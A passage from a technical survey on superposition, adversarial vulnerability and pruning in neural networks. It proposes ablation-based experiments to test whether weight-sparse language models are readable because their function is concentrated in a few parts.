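Elhage and colleagues derived this argument from their toy models. Each feature i has a direction Wᵢ, a list of numbers that gives its effect on each hidden unit. The network adds up the directions of the features that are present, each multiplied by its strength xᵢ. To read feature j back, it multiplies the total by Wⱼ, unit by unit, and sums the results:

reading of feature j = xⱼ(Wⱼ · Wⱼ) + sum over the other features of xᵢ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)

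If every direction has length 1, the first term is xⱼ. The second term is interference. It is zero if the directions are perpendicular, but they can't all be perpendicular when there are more features than units.

Suppose 20 unimportant features each leak 0.1 of their strength into the target. An attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 shifts the target by 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2. If some of the leaks are negative, the attacker lowers those features instead. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the target by about 0.04. A network can therefore work well on ordinary inputs, where few features are present at once, and still be vulnerable to a deliberate attack.

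How much interference helps an attacker depends on how the attack is limited. If the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.1, changing the target feature shifts it by 0.1, and interference from changes to the other features adds another 0.2, which triples the effect. If the limit is on the total size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), the best attack is only about 10% stronger than changing the target alone, because changing the other features leaves less room to change the target.

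Elhage and colleagues limited the total size of the change to 10% of the average input's size. Vulnerability still rose more than threefold as superposition formed, because their models had much more interference than this example. Vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

The pentagon, in which five features share two dimensions, suggests why. The dot products of one feature's direction with all five directions, including its own, are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. Their squares add up to 2.5, the number of features divided by the number of dimensions. Before any filtering, the largest squared error that an attack of fixed size can cause in that feature's reading is proportional to this sum.

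More training data wouldn't necessarily remove the weakness, since superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited data. But Elhage and colleagues hesitate to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because there are other good explanations for them.

### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

A correlation in toy models doesn't show whether superposition causes vulnerability to adversarial attacks or the reverse. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tried to change each in turn. They trained 30 models that compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units, and varied how often each feature was present, from always to 10% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition and more vulnerability. With the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used, the correlation between features per dimension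 and vulnerability was about 0.99.

Making features rarer changes the data as well as the superposition, so this test can't cleanly separate their effects. Gorton and Lewis argue that rarer features should otherwise make a model harder to attack, so the true effect of superposition may be larger. With a second attack, which followed the slope of the loss, vulnerability also dipped when the features formed opposite pairs. The arrangement of the superposition therefore seems to matter as well as the amount.

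Gorton and Lewis then trained the models on an equal mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs. This made the models less vulnerable, and they stored fewer features per dimension. In a pair of models they compared in detail, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary model as in the robust one.

Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in a real image classifier, so they could test only whether making a model more robust changes its superposition. They took versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths, and trained sparse autoencoders to reconstruct each version's activations from 8, 16 or 32 active features. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust versions, which they take as a sign of less superposition.

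They say they have no other hypothesis for why the reconstruction would improve, but adversarial training might also have made the activations vary along fewer directions. A few features could then reconstruct them better whether or not those features interfered. Elimadi's explanation, below, also involves a network that represents less.

Attacks also changed how many autoencoder features were active. In the last layer, a strong attack that takes many small steps raised the average from 126 to 351, but a simpler one-step attack raised it only to 128. The increase to 351 fits the idea that attacks work by activating many interfering features. But unusual images might activate more features even without an attack, and Gorton and Lewis give no comparable figure for random noise.

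### Predicting the attack from the geometry

If attacks exploit interference, their form should be predictable from the directions of the features. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this on an artificial task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input holds several pieces of evidence for each class, and the right answer is the class with the highest total. The network must pass the evidence through fewer dimensions than there are classes. The researchers can recalculate the right answer after any change to the input, so they can tell whether an attack caused a real error or changed the right answer.

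To push the network from class j to class k, the best change to each input is proportional to:

(direction of that input) · (direction of k − direction of j)

For example, let class 1 point along (1, 0), class 2 along (0, 1) and class 3 along (0.71, 0.71). The best attack from class 1 to class 2 moves along (−1, 1). The dot product of this direction with class 3's is zero, so the attack doesn't change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 instead points along (0.71, −0.71), the dot product is about −1.4, and the attack strongly lowers the evidence for class 3, even though class 3 is neither the true class nor the target.

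The attacks that a standard search found closely matched this formula, with a cosine similarity (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Attacks also transferred between networks with similar arrangements. An attack designed for one network worked on another 98% of the time when correlations in the training data forced nearly the same arrangement, but only 5% of the time when the data left the arrangement to chance.

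Accuracy under attack fell as the researchers packed in more classes:

| Size of the network's narrow layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The fall can't be due to the task getting harder with more classes, because the network with ten classes in five dimensions scored 87.2%, while the one with eight classes in two dimensions scored 11.1%.

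Stevinson and colleagues then moved to vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They narrowed the layer before the final scores to between two and ten dimensions, and let the attack change each pixel by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels. The match below is the correlation between the predicted and actual push towards the eight classes that are neither the true class nor the target:

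| Dimensions | Match with predicted attack | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The geometry predicted the attack better when the layer was narrower. Some of this is arithmetic, since with two dimensions all ten scores depend on the same two numbers and can't vary independently. A similar pattern appeared without a narrow layer when a stronger penalty on large weights made the network use fewer dimensions. As the effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6, the match between the geometry and the attack rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

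But the last column of the table is a problem for the larger claim, because the network was still wrong on more than 86% of attacked images after widening the layer had removed most of the interference between classes. Stevinson and colleagues point to these figures as evidence that low capacity doesn't explain the vulnerability. Interference in the final layer can thus shape an attack without determining whether it succeeds. The vulnerability could come from interference in earlier layers, which the researchers didn't widen, or from something else. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

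### Robust models may simply store less

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, argues instead that adversarial training makes a network stop using non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to share the same space. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks rely partly on these features, which are patterns that help predict the right answer but that a tiny change to the input can erase or reverse. On Elimadi's account, the fall in superposition would be a by-product of robustness rather than its cause.

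Elimadi used the same kind of toy model, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, but made 30 features strong to represent robust features and 70 faint to represent non-robust ones. After adversarial training, the model dropped exactly the 70 faint features at all four feature sparsity levels tested. After ordinary training, it dropped none of them at the two highest sparsity levels.

The design makes this result hard to avoid. A strong feature is 30 times as large as a faint one, so losing it adds 900 times as much squared error. The attack is about five times the size of a typical faint feature, so it can easily erase one or create a false one. A network trained against such attacks therefore gains little by storing features that small. Elimadi also chose the four levels because adversarially trained models consistently dropped more features at those levels, so the results don't show how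 general the effect is.

Still, the account matters for interpretability. A robust model might be easier to interpret because it leaves out patterns that an ordinary model uses, rather than because it represents the same patterns more cleanly. Someone who studied the robust model to understand the ordinary one would then miss those patterns.

### Whether pruning helps

None of these experiments used networks trained to have sparse weights. Pruned networks are the nearest substitute, and the results for them conflict.

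*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, cites a 2019 result by Cosentino and colleagues in which image classifiers with up to about 96% of their weights removed could outperform the originals under attack. In *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026), networks with 80% of their weights removed outperformed dense ones at nearly every attack strength on two image datasets. But the dense networks had ordinary training, while the sparse ones came from a method designed to help networks handle new kinds of images, so the advantage may come from which weights the method chose rather than from having fewer of them.

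Dangarikar and Merkel found that pruning had almost no effect on the robustness of their small digit classifiers. Accuracy under a strong attack was 91.2% without pruning and 89.6% with 80% of the weights removed, and it typically varied by more than a percentage point across the five runs at each pruning level. All of these networks had adversarial training, as in their fault tests. Dangarikar and Merkel also cite work by Wang, Ding and colleagues in which heavy pruning clearly reduced robustness.

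Part of the conflict may come from treating two kinds of sparsity as one. Giving each unit fewer connections can reduce how much an attacker can change its output. Suppose one unit takes 100 inputs with weights of 0.1, and another takes four inputs with weights of 0.5. In both units, the squares of the weights sum to 1. If an attacker can change every input by up to 0.01, the first unit's weighted sum can change by up to 0.1, and the second's by only 0.02. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) uses this kind of argument to explain why classifiers were more robust when each feature they received depended on only a few inputs.

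Concentrating a layer's strength in a few units has the opposite effect, as Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, show. They derive an upper limit on how much a layer can amplify a change when the attacker can alter every input by a small amount. If the weak connections are exactly zero and everything else stays fixed, then:

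limit on amplification ∝ √(connections per unit) / (number of dominant units)

Cutting the connections per unit from 100 to 4 lowers the limit by a factor of five, but cutting the number of dominant units from 50 to 10 raises it by the same factor. A method that did both could raise or lower the limit. This is only an upper limit, so a real network may not follow it closely.

Barsbey and colleagues mainly tested the second effect. They trained networks with a penalty that concentrates the weights in fewer units, and accuracy under attack fell as the penalty grew stronger. This happened in fully connected networks, ResNet18 and vision transformers, and it persisted with adversarial training. The concentrated networks were also more vulnerable to single changes that cause errors on many images.

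A weak penalty sometimes improved robustness slightly at first. With the ordinary version of the penalty, which also shrinks the weights, robustness rose before it fell. Smaller weights amplify changes to the input less, so some reported benefits of pruning could come from the size of the remaining weights rather than their number.

### Resisting attacks while depending on every part

It might seem that a network has to choose between the two weaknesses, with separate units failing when someone removes one and shared units failing when someone alters the input. But sharing units because there are too few of them is different from spreading features over units to spare. Three small designs show the difference:

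| Design | Interference when intact | After losing one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Four features, each with its own unit | None | One feature disappears and the others are unaffected |
| Four features spread evenly over four units, in perpendicular directions | None | Every feature's reading falls from 1 to 0.75, and each leaks 0.25 into the others |
| Five features in two units, as a pentagon | Up to 0.81 between two features | The remaining unit can't keep five features apart |

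The first design has no interference for an attacker to exploit but depends completely on each unit. The second resists the same attacks and loses no feature outright, but its units would be harder for a person to interpret. The third is weak in both ways, so superposition doesn't provide redundancy just because each feature involves many units.

A network can resist altered inputs and still be fragile to lost parts. Dangarikar and Merkel found that adversarial training made their networks harder to fool but less tolerant of deleted weights. They suggest that deleting weights undoes the extra distance that adversarial training puts between the training examples and the boundary where the answer changes, but they haven't confirmed this. Another possibility, based on Elimadi's account, is that a network that no longer uses its weaker cues has fewer to rely on when it loses a strong one.

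A model with little superposition can still be fragile to altered inputs. The bracket-counting circuit that Gao and colleagues traced fails on a stray bracket because it counts by averaging, and removing interference wouldn't fix that.

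## Experiments that could tell the two readings apart

When Gao and colleagues deleted the nodes of a sparse circuit, the model could no longer do that circuit's task. One reading is that sparse training makes the important parts easier to find without changing how many there are. The other is that it makes a function readable by concentrating it in a few parts that nothing else can replace. Deleting the circuit would destroy the behaviour under either reading, so repeating the test on more circuits wouldn't show which is right. Either reading could also explain why removing an 11-neuron circuit from Korznikov and colleagues' model with sparse activations cut the probability of the right word to about a fifth of its original value.

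Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, show what a more decisive test needs by strengthening one claim in stages. They start with the claim that neurons selective for a feature are "the foundation" of how a network works, which can't be disproved because it makes no specific prediction. A better version predicts that deleting selective neurons lowers accuracy, but they rate this as only average. Their strong version predicts how large the drop should be and on which images. They also name a rival explanation, that the network relies on combinations of neurons, and a result that would favour it. By this standard, deleting a sparse circuit is an average test because, although it could have failed, both readings predict that it would succeed.

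### Matching the models

A better design would combine five steps. As a whole it is a proposal, although researchers have already tried several of the pieces:

1. Train sparse and dense models on the same data to the same loss, from several random starting points.
2. Delete each part alone and record how much the loss rises.
3. Delete pairs and larger groups, to find parts that back each other up.
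4. Score how readable the parts are, using a method that ignores those losses.
5. Change one property, such as concentration, while holding sparsity fixed, and measure everything again.

A sparse model usually predicts worse than a dense one of the same shape, so a dense model with the same loss has to be smaller or less trained, which introduces another difference. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compare the sparse model with two dense ones, one with the same loss and one with the same number of neurons. If the sparse model differs from both in the same direction, neither loss nor width is likely to explain the difference.

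They trained 35 models, covering seven widths and five settings for how many neurons can be active, and found that the loss roughly followed a formula:

loss ≈ 1.70 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

M is the width of each neuron layer relative to the residual stream, the model's running list of numbers, and K is the number of neurons active on each token. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers about 2.3 times wider cancels the increase. A researcher could use a formula like this to choose widths that keep the loss constant as sparsity changes. But all 35 models share one random seed, and the sparsity limit applies to activations, not weights.

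Gao and colleagues released their weight-sparse models and the circuits they found in them. They didn't release the training data, according to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, which used another collection of Python code instead. Outsiders therefore can't train a dense model on the same text for comparison.

A better starting point is the sparse and dense pair that Drori trained for *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Both models have the same architecture and were trained on the public SimpleStories dataset. Drori also released his training code, which ran about three times as fast as OpenAI's in his tests. Models this small take little enough compute to train many times, so a researcher could add more seeds and adjust the dense model until the losses match.

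*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) illustrates how badly results from one or two runs can mislead. Mishra ranked the attention heads of small reasoning models in two ways, removed the lowest-ranked heads, and compared the remaining accuracy. In one model with 7 billion weights, the difference in accuracy between the two rankings was −7, +23 and −19 percentage points in three runs that differed only in the sample of worked problems used to rank the heads.

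### Measuring concentration and interaction

The design needs a definition of how much each part matters, how unevenly importance is spread, and how parts depend on each other. If dᵢ is the rise in loss after deleting part i, and dᵢⱼ is the rise after deleting parts i and j together, then:

effective number of important parts = (sum of dᵢ)² / (sum of dᵢ²)

interaction of i and j = dᵢⱼ − dᵢ − dⱼ

The effective number is 1 if only one part matters and n if n parts matter equally. The interaction is positive when losing both parts does more harm than the sum of the harms from losing each alone, as happens with backups, and negative when the harms overlap. For example, if two parts perform consecutive steps in one calculation, the harm might be 0.5 whether one or both are lost, which gives an interaction of 0.5 − (0.5 + 0.5) = −0.5.

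Three constructed cases show why both measures are necessary. The first two assume that the effects of separate deletions add up:

| | One dominant part | Ten equal parts | Two backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss from deleting each part alone | 0.80, then four of 0.05 | 0.10 each | 0 each |
| Effective number of important parts | 1.5 | 10 | undefined |
| Rise after deleting the most important part | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 |
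| Rise after deleting the two most important parts | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Rise after deleting every part | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

In the first case, the losses sum to 1.00 and their squares to 0.65, which gives 1.00² / 0.65, or about 1.5. In the second, the squares sum to 0.10, which gives 10. Deleting the whole circuit does almost the same damage in all three cases, so that test can't distinguish them.

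Deleting either backup alone has no effect, so the formula for the effective number gives 0/0. If the same model also had two trivial parts with deletion effects of 0.01 each, the effective number would be 2, but it would reflect the trivial parts instead of the backups. Deleting both backups together shows that they matter, because their interaction is 0.90.

Researchers have found such pairs in real networks. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes two units in a small digit classifier. The network misclassified more than half of the sixes when both units were deleted, though it had recognised all of them when either was deleted alone. *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system* (2019) reports 57 pairs of neurons that are essential only as pairs in a simulation of a small worm. It also reports a search for groups of three, which a test of pairs would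 miss.

The word "redundancy" can cause confusion here because some researchers use it for the opposite sign of interaction. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that, in a model of gene activity, deleting two related features together always did less harm than the sum of their separate effects. This negative interaction shows that the features' effects overlap, but not that the model could lose either one safely.

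### Finding backups without testing every pair

A model with 10,000 nodes has about 50 million pairs, so researchers usually test only some of them. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) applied the interaction formula to two language models, choosing pairs from the 20 or 30 neurons that mattered most individually. The interactions were noisy and didn't add up to a consistent correction. Choosing pairs this way would miss the two backups in the third case, because neither matters individually.

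An alternative is to delete large random sets of nodes many times, then estimate which nodes and pairs account for the damage. If each trial deletes a tenth of the nodes, any given pair is deleted together in about 1% of trials, so 10,000 trials delete each pair about 100 times. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) used a version of this method that deleted 75% of the attention heads in each trial. Deleting heads one at a time had little effect on most inputs. When each trial deleted more than half of the heads, the method could account for the model's behaviour with fewer heads than when it deleted a smaller share.

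Deleting most of a network can change how the rest works, so it would be sensible to start by deleting small sets of components and to check the suspected pairs directly.

### Noise and the size of a part

Measurement errors can distort the effective number. Suppose the model with ten equal parts also has 10,000 parts that do nothing, and each measurement has a typical error of 0.001. If a researcher sets negative measurements to zero but keeps positive ones, the errors add about 4 to the sum of the losses, and the effective number rises from 10 to about 240. For the same reason, a dense model with many parts that have little effect could look much less concentrated than it is. Ignoring measurements below a threshold based on the error would remove most of this distortion.

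The effect of deleting one neuron can be too small to measure. In a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights and 250,880 neurons, Mishra found that deleting one neuron typically changed the loss by 0.000024, well below the measurement floor of 0.0001. Rankings of single neurons from two halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.06, compared with 0.78 for groups of 100 neurons.

Adding up the effects of deleting single neurons didn't predict the effect of deleting a group either. Mishra compared the two for 50 groups of 100 neurons. The sum was negative for every group, so deleting the group should have lowered the loss, but it raised the loss in 90% of cases.

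Smaller models allow finer measurements. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports a measurement floor of about 0.000001 for single weights. Researchers could use the same group size for the sparse and dense models, choosing the smallest that gives a repeatable ranking in both. Larger groups hide concentration because a group with one vital neuron and 99 useless ones looks the same as a group of 100 slightly useful ones.

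Nodes are better than weights for the main comparison. A sparse and a dense model with the same architecture have the same number of nodes, but the dense one may have 50 times as many nonzero weights.

### Curves of damage

A researcher should also plot how the loss rises as nodes are deleted, first in random order and then from most to least important. The random curve measures fault tolerance, and the ordered curve approximates the worst case. A wide gap between them means that a few nodes carry much of the function. The researcher has to recalculate the ranking after each deletion, because a backup node becomes important once the node it backs up is gone. The plots should show both the number and the share of nodes deleted, because the choice of unit can reverse which model looks more fragile.

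Comparing two models at a single point on these curves can mislead. When Mishra removed attention heads, starting with the least important, accuracy stayed near its original level and then fell sharply. The models lost half their accuracy once 12% to 15% of their heads were gone. In the smaller models, the fall was so steep that Mishra had to remove heads one at a time to trace it. At a fixed number of deletions, one model's accuracy could already have collapsed while the other's had not, even if the two collapse only a few deletions apart. It is better to compare the number of deletions that halves each model's performance.

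The results also depend on which tokens are used to score importance. Mishra's models write out their reasoning first and have usually stated the answer before they reach the answer tokens, so the loss on those tokens is close to zero. In one model, a ranking based on the answer tokens gave 97% of all importance to a single head. Pruning the two smaller models with that ranking left them about 28 and 32 points less accurate than pruning them with a ranking based on the reasoning.

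Mishra had predicted that this error would do more harm in models where the answer-based ranking was more concentrated. Across four models, the correlation was −0.80, opposite to the predicted direction. This is very weak evidence, because ranking four models at random would give a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, a third of the time.

Mishra also cautions that both highly concentrated models were the larger ones, but this doesn't match the paper's own figures. The two most concentrated models were the two trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, and one of them was small. In any case, the experiment tested whether a concentrated ranking is a bad guide to pruning, not whether a concentrated network breaks more easily. Mishra's suggested follow-up, which would vary concentration among models of the same size, would be more useful here too.

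### Controls

The replacement value should suit the question. Zeros are closer to a real fault, while averages or values from other inputs are better for judging what information a part carries. Values from other inputs can miss part of a circuit, however. Gao and colleagues point out that, in their task about whether a variable is a set or a string, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so copying values from one prompt to the other would leave the name unchanged and miss the part of the circuit that tracks it. Using several kinds of replacement shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tried zeros and averages, and its conclusions held for both.

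Researchers should identify the most important part on one set of inputs and measure the damage from removing it on another. The largest of several thousand noisy measurements is partly due to chance, so using the same inputs for both steps would exaggerate the worst loss. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* selected circuits using 1,000 examples of each task and tested them on 200 others. The test inputs should also include cases where a shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as Drori's prompts with two people of the same gender.

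Deleting any large set of parts harms a model somewhat, so experiments should compare deleting a circuit with deleting random sets of the same size and mix of components. This can be impossible for large circuits. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studied 443 of the 1,024 attention heads in Pythia-2.8B. The group included more than half of the heads in 17 layers, which left too few others for a non-overlapping control matched by layer. The best available control shared 222 heads with the group, and deleting that control destroyed 90.5% of the behaviour. Small circuits have a practical advantage because they always leave enough other nodes for a comparison.

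Researchers also need to test each deletion on unrelated tasks, because a part that every task needs will look vital to whichever one they are studying. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found this problem in circuits made of attention heads and whole neuron layers. Deleting a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than deleting another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with a second method of finding circuits. Deleting circuits made of single neurons damaged their own tasks far more than other tasks. But these circuits varied between examples of the same task, and the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example.

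Finally, the readability score has to be independent of importance. That rules out the score for single weights in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, which divides by each weight's effect on the loss. The labelling test that Korznikov and colleagues used is more suitable because it depends only on when a neuron is active. They also chose the neurons at random. Whoever does the labelling shouldn't know which neurons are important.

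Leavitt and Morcos describe another useful check, which is to replace a network's weights with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues did this and found that many methods for highlighting the parts of an image behind a network's decision still gave nearly the same picture. A readability score should fall sharply on a randomised copy of the model. If it doesn't, the score probably reflects patterns in the text rather than anything the model learned.

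### Changing one property at a time

A matched comparison could show that sparse models are more concentrated, but not that they are readable because of it. To find that out, researchers would have to change concentration while keeping sparsity the same. One way is to add a penalty during training:

total loss = prediction loss + λ / (effective number of important parts)

The penalty is largest when one part does everything, and λ sets its strength. The number of nonzero weights stays the same. Deleting every part at every training step would take far too long, so the researchers would have to use gradients to estimate the losses, then check the estimates with real deletions at the end. Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity in image classifiers in a similar way, but no one seems to have tried this with concentration in weight-sparse language models.

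If the penalty spreads importance over more parts and the model stays equally accurate and readable, its readability didn't depend on concentration. If readability falls steadily as the effective number rises, the two are probably linked. But the penalty only covers single deletions, so the network could satisfy it either by spreading a function out or by adding backups. Deleting pairs of parts would show which had happened.

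Another option is to delete random nodes during training, so that the network learns to work without any particular one. The network could keep separate, readable copies of each mechanism, or it could spread each mechanism over many nodes. Dropout seemed to spread mechanisms out in the place classifier that Zhou and colleagues studied, but that network had no limit on its weights. In a sparse model, backups use up some of the allowed weights, so the model should be compared with a sparse model trained without deletions that has the same number of nonzero weights and the same loss.

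### Copying a critical part

The most direct test is to add two copies of a readable part that the model can't function without. Engineers have long protected aircraft and spacecraft electronics this way. *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which three identical modules do the same job and a voter takes the majority result. With only two modules, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which module is right, and using more than three usually adds cost for little benefit.

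Neurons produce numbers rather than votes, so the median takes the place of the majority. If three copies should all output 10 and one fails and outputs 0, the median is still 10, whereas the average falls to 6.7. The median also copes with a bit flip that makes one output enormous, which would ruin an average. *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes* (2022) builds a median out of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. For three outputs a, b and c, three such units are enough:

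low = a − ReLU(a − b)

high = b + ReLU(a − b)

mid = high − ReLU(high − c)

median = mid + ReLU(low − mid)

When the copies agree, all three ReLU units output zero, so deleting one changes nothing. The channel that carries the median onwards is still a single point of failure, as is any channel that supplies all three copies, so a complete design would have to protect those too.

Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing strings would be a good place to start. It has only 9 edges, so three copies would have 27, plus the medians that combine them, and a reader would only need to learn one more fact, that the copies are identical. Researchers would then delete each copy in turn and repeat the readability test. If the model stays readable and still closes strings correctly, the circuit did not have to be fragile to be readable.

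This outcome is likely, because the copies compute the same thing by design. So the test can show that a network can be both readable and robust, but not that ordinary training produces such networks. The number of parts that need copies would be more informative. Copying ten critical nodes in a model with 10,000 would barely enlarge it, while copying thousands would undo much of the benefit of sparsity. *When Neurons Fail* (2017) derives limits on how many failed neurons a network can tolerate, and notes that tolerance always requires more neurons than the task needs.

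Researchers could then continue training the model with the copies under the same limit on nonzero weights. Training might gradually remove the copies or change their function. If this happened much faster than in a dense model with the same copies, it would be good evidence that sparse training removes redundancy.

### What each reading predicts

The predictions below are for sparse and dense models with the same data and loss, and for the changes to sparse models described above:

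| Test | Sparsity only makes the parts easier to find | Sparsity makes parts readable by concentrating function |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a whole sparse circuit | Behaviour fails | Behaviour fails |
| Effective number of important nodes | Similar in both models | Lower in the sparse model |
| Delete the most important node | Similar damage | More damage in the sparse model |
| Delete pairs of nodes | Backups equally common | Fewer backups in the sparse model |
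| Delete nodes in order of importance | Similar curves | Sparse model fails after fewer deletions |
| Penalise concentration at fixed sparsity | Readability stays the same | Readability falls |
| Train with random deletion | Model becomes robust and stays readable | Model becomes robust but harder to read |
| Copy critical parts, then keep training | Copies last as long as in a dense model | Copies disappear faster than in a dense model |

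Self-repair could blur the comparison of single deletions, so researchers should measure each part's direct contribution as well as the rise in loss.

The results might not all support the same reading. For example, sparse models could have a lower effective number than dense ones but stay readable when a penalty raises that number. Sparse training would then concentrate function, but only as a side effect that a developer could remove. Or sparse models might have the same effective number as dense ones but fewer backups, which would make them more fragile but no more concentrated.

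With so many possible outcomes, researchers could easily find a favourable interpretation afterwards. They should record their predictions in advance, as Mishra did, and also decide how large a difference would count. For example, they might require the sparse models' effective number to be less than half that of the dense models in at least nine of ten pairs of seeds.
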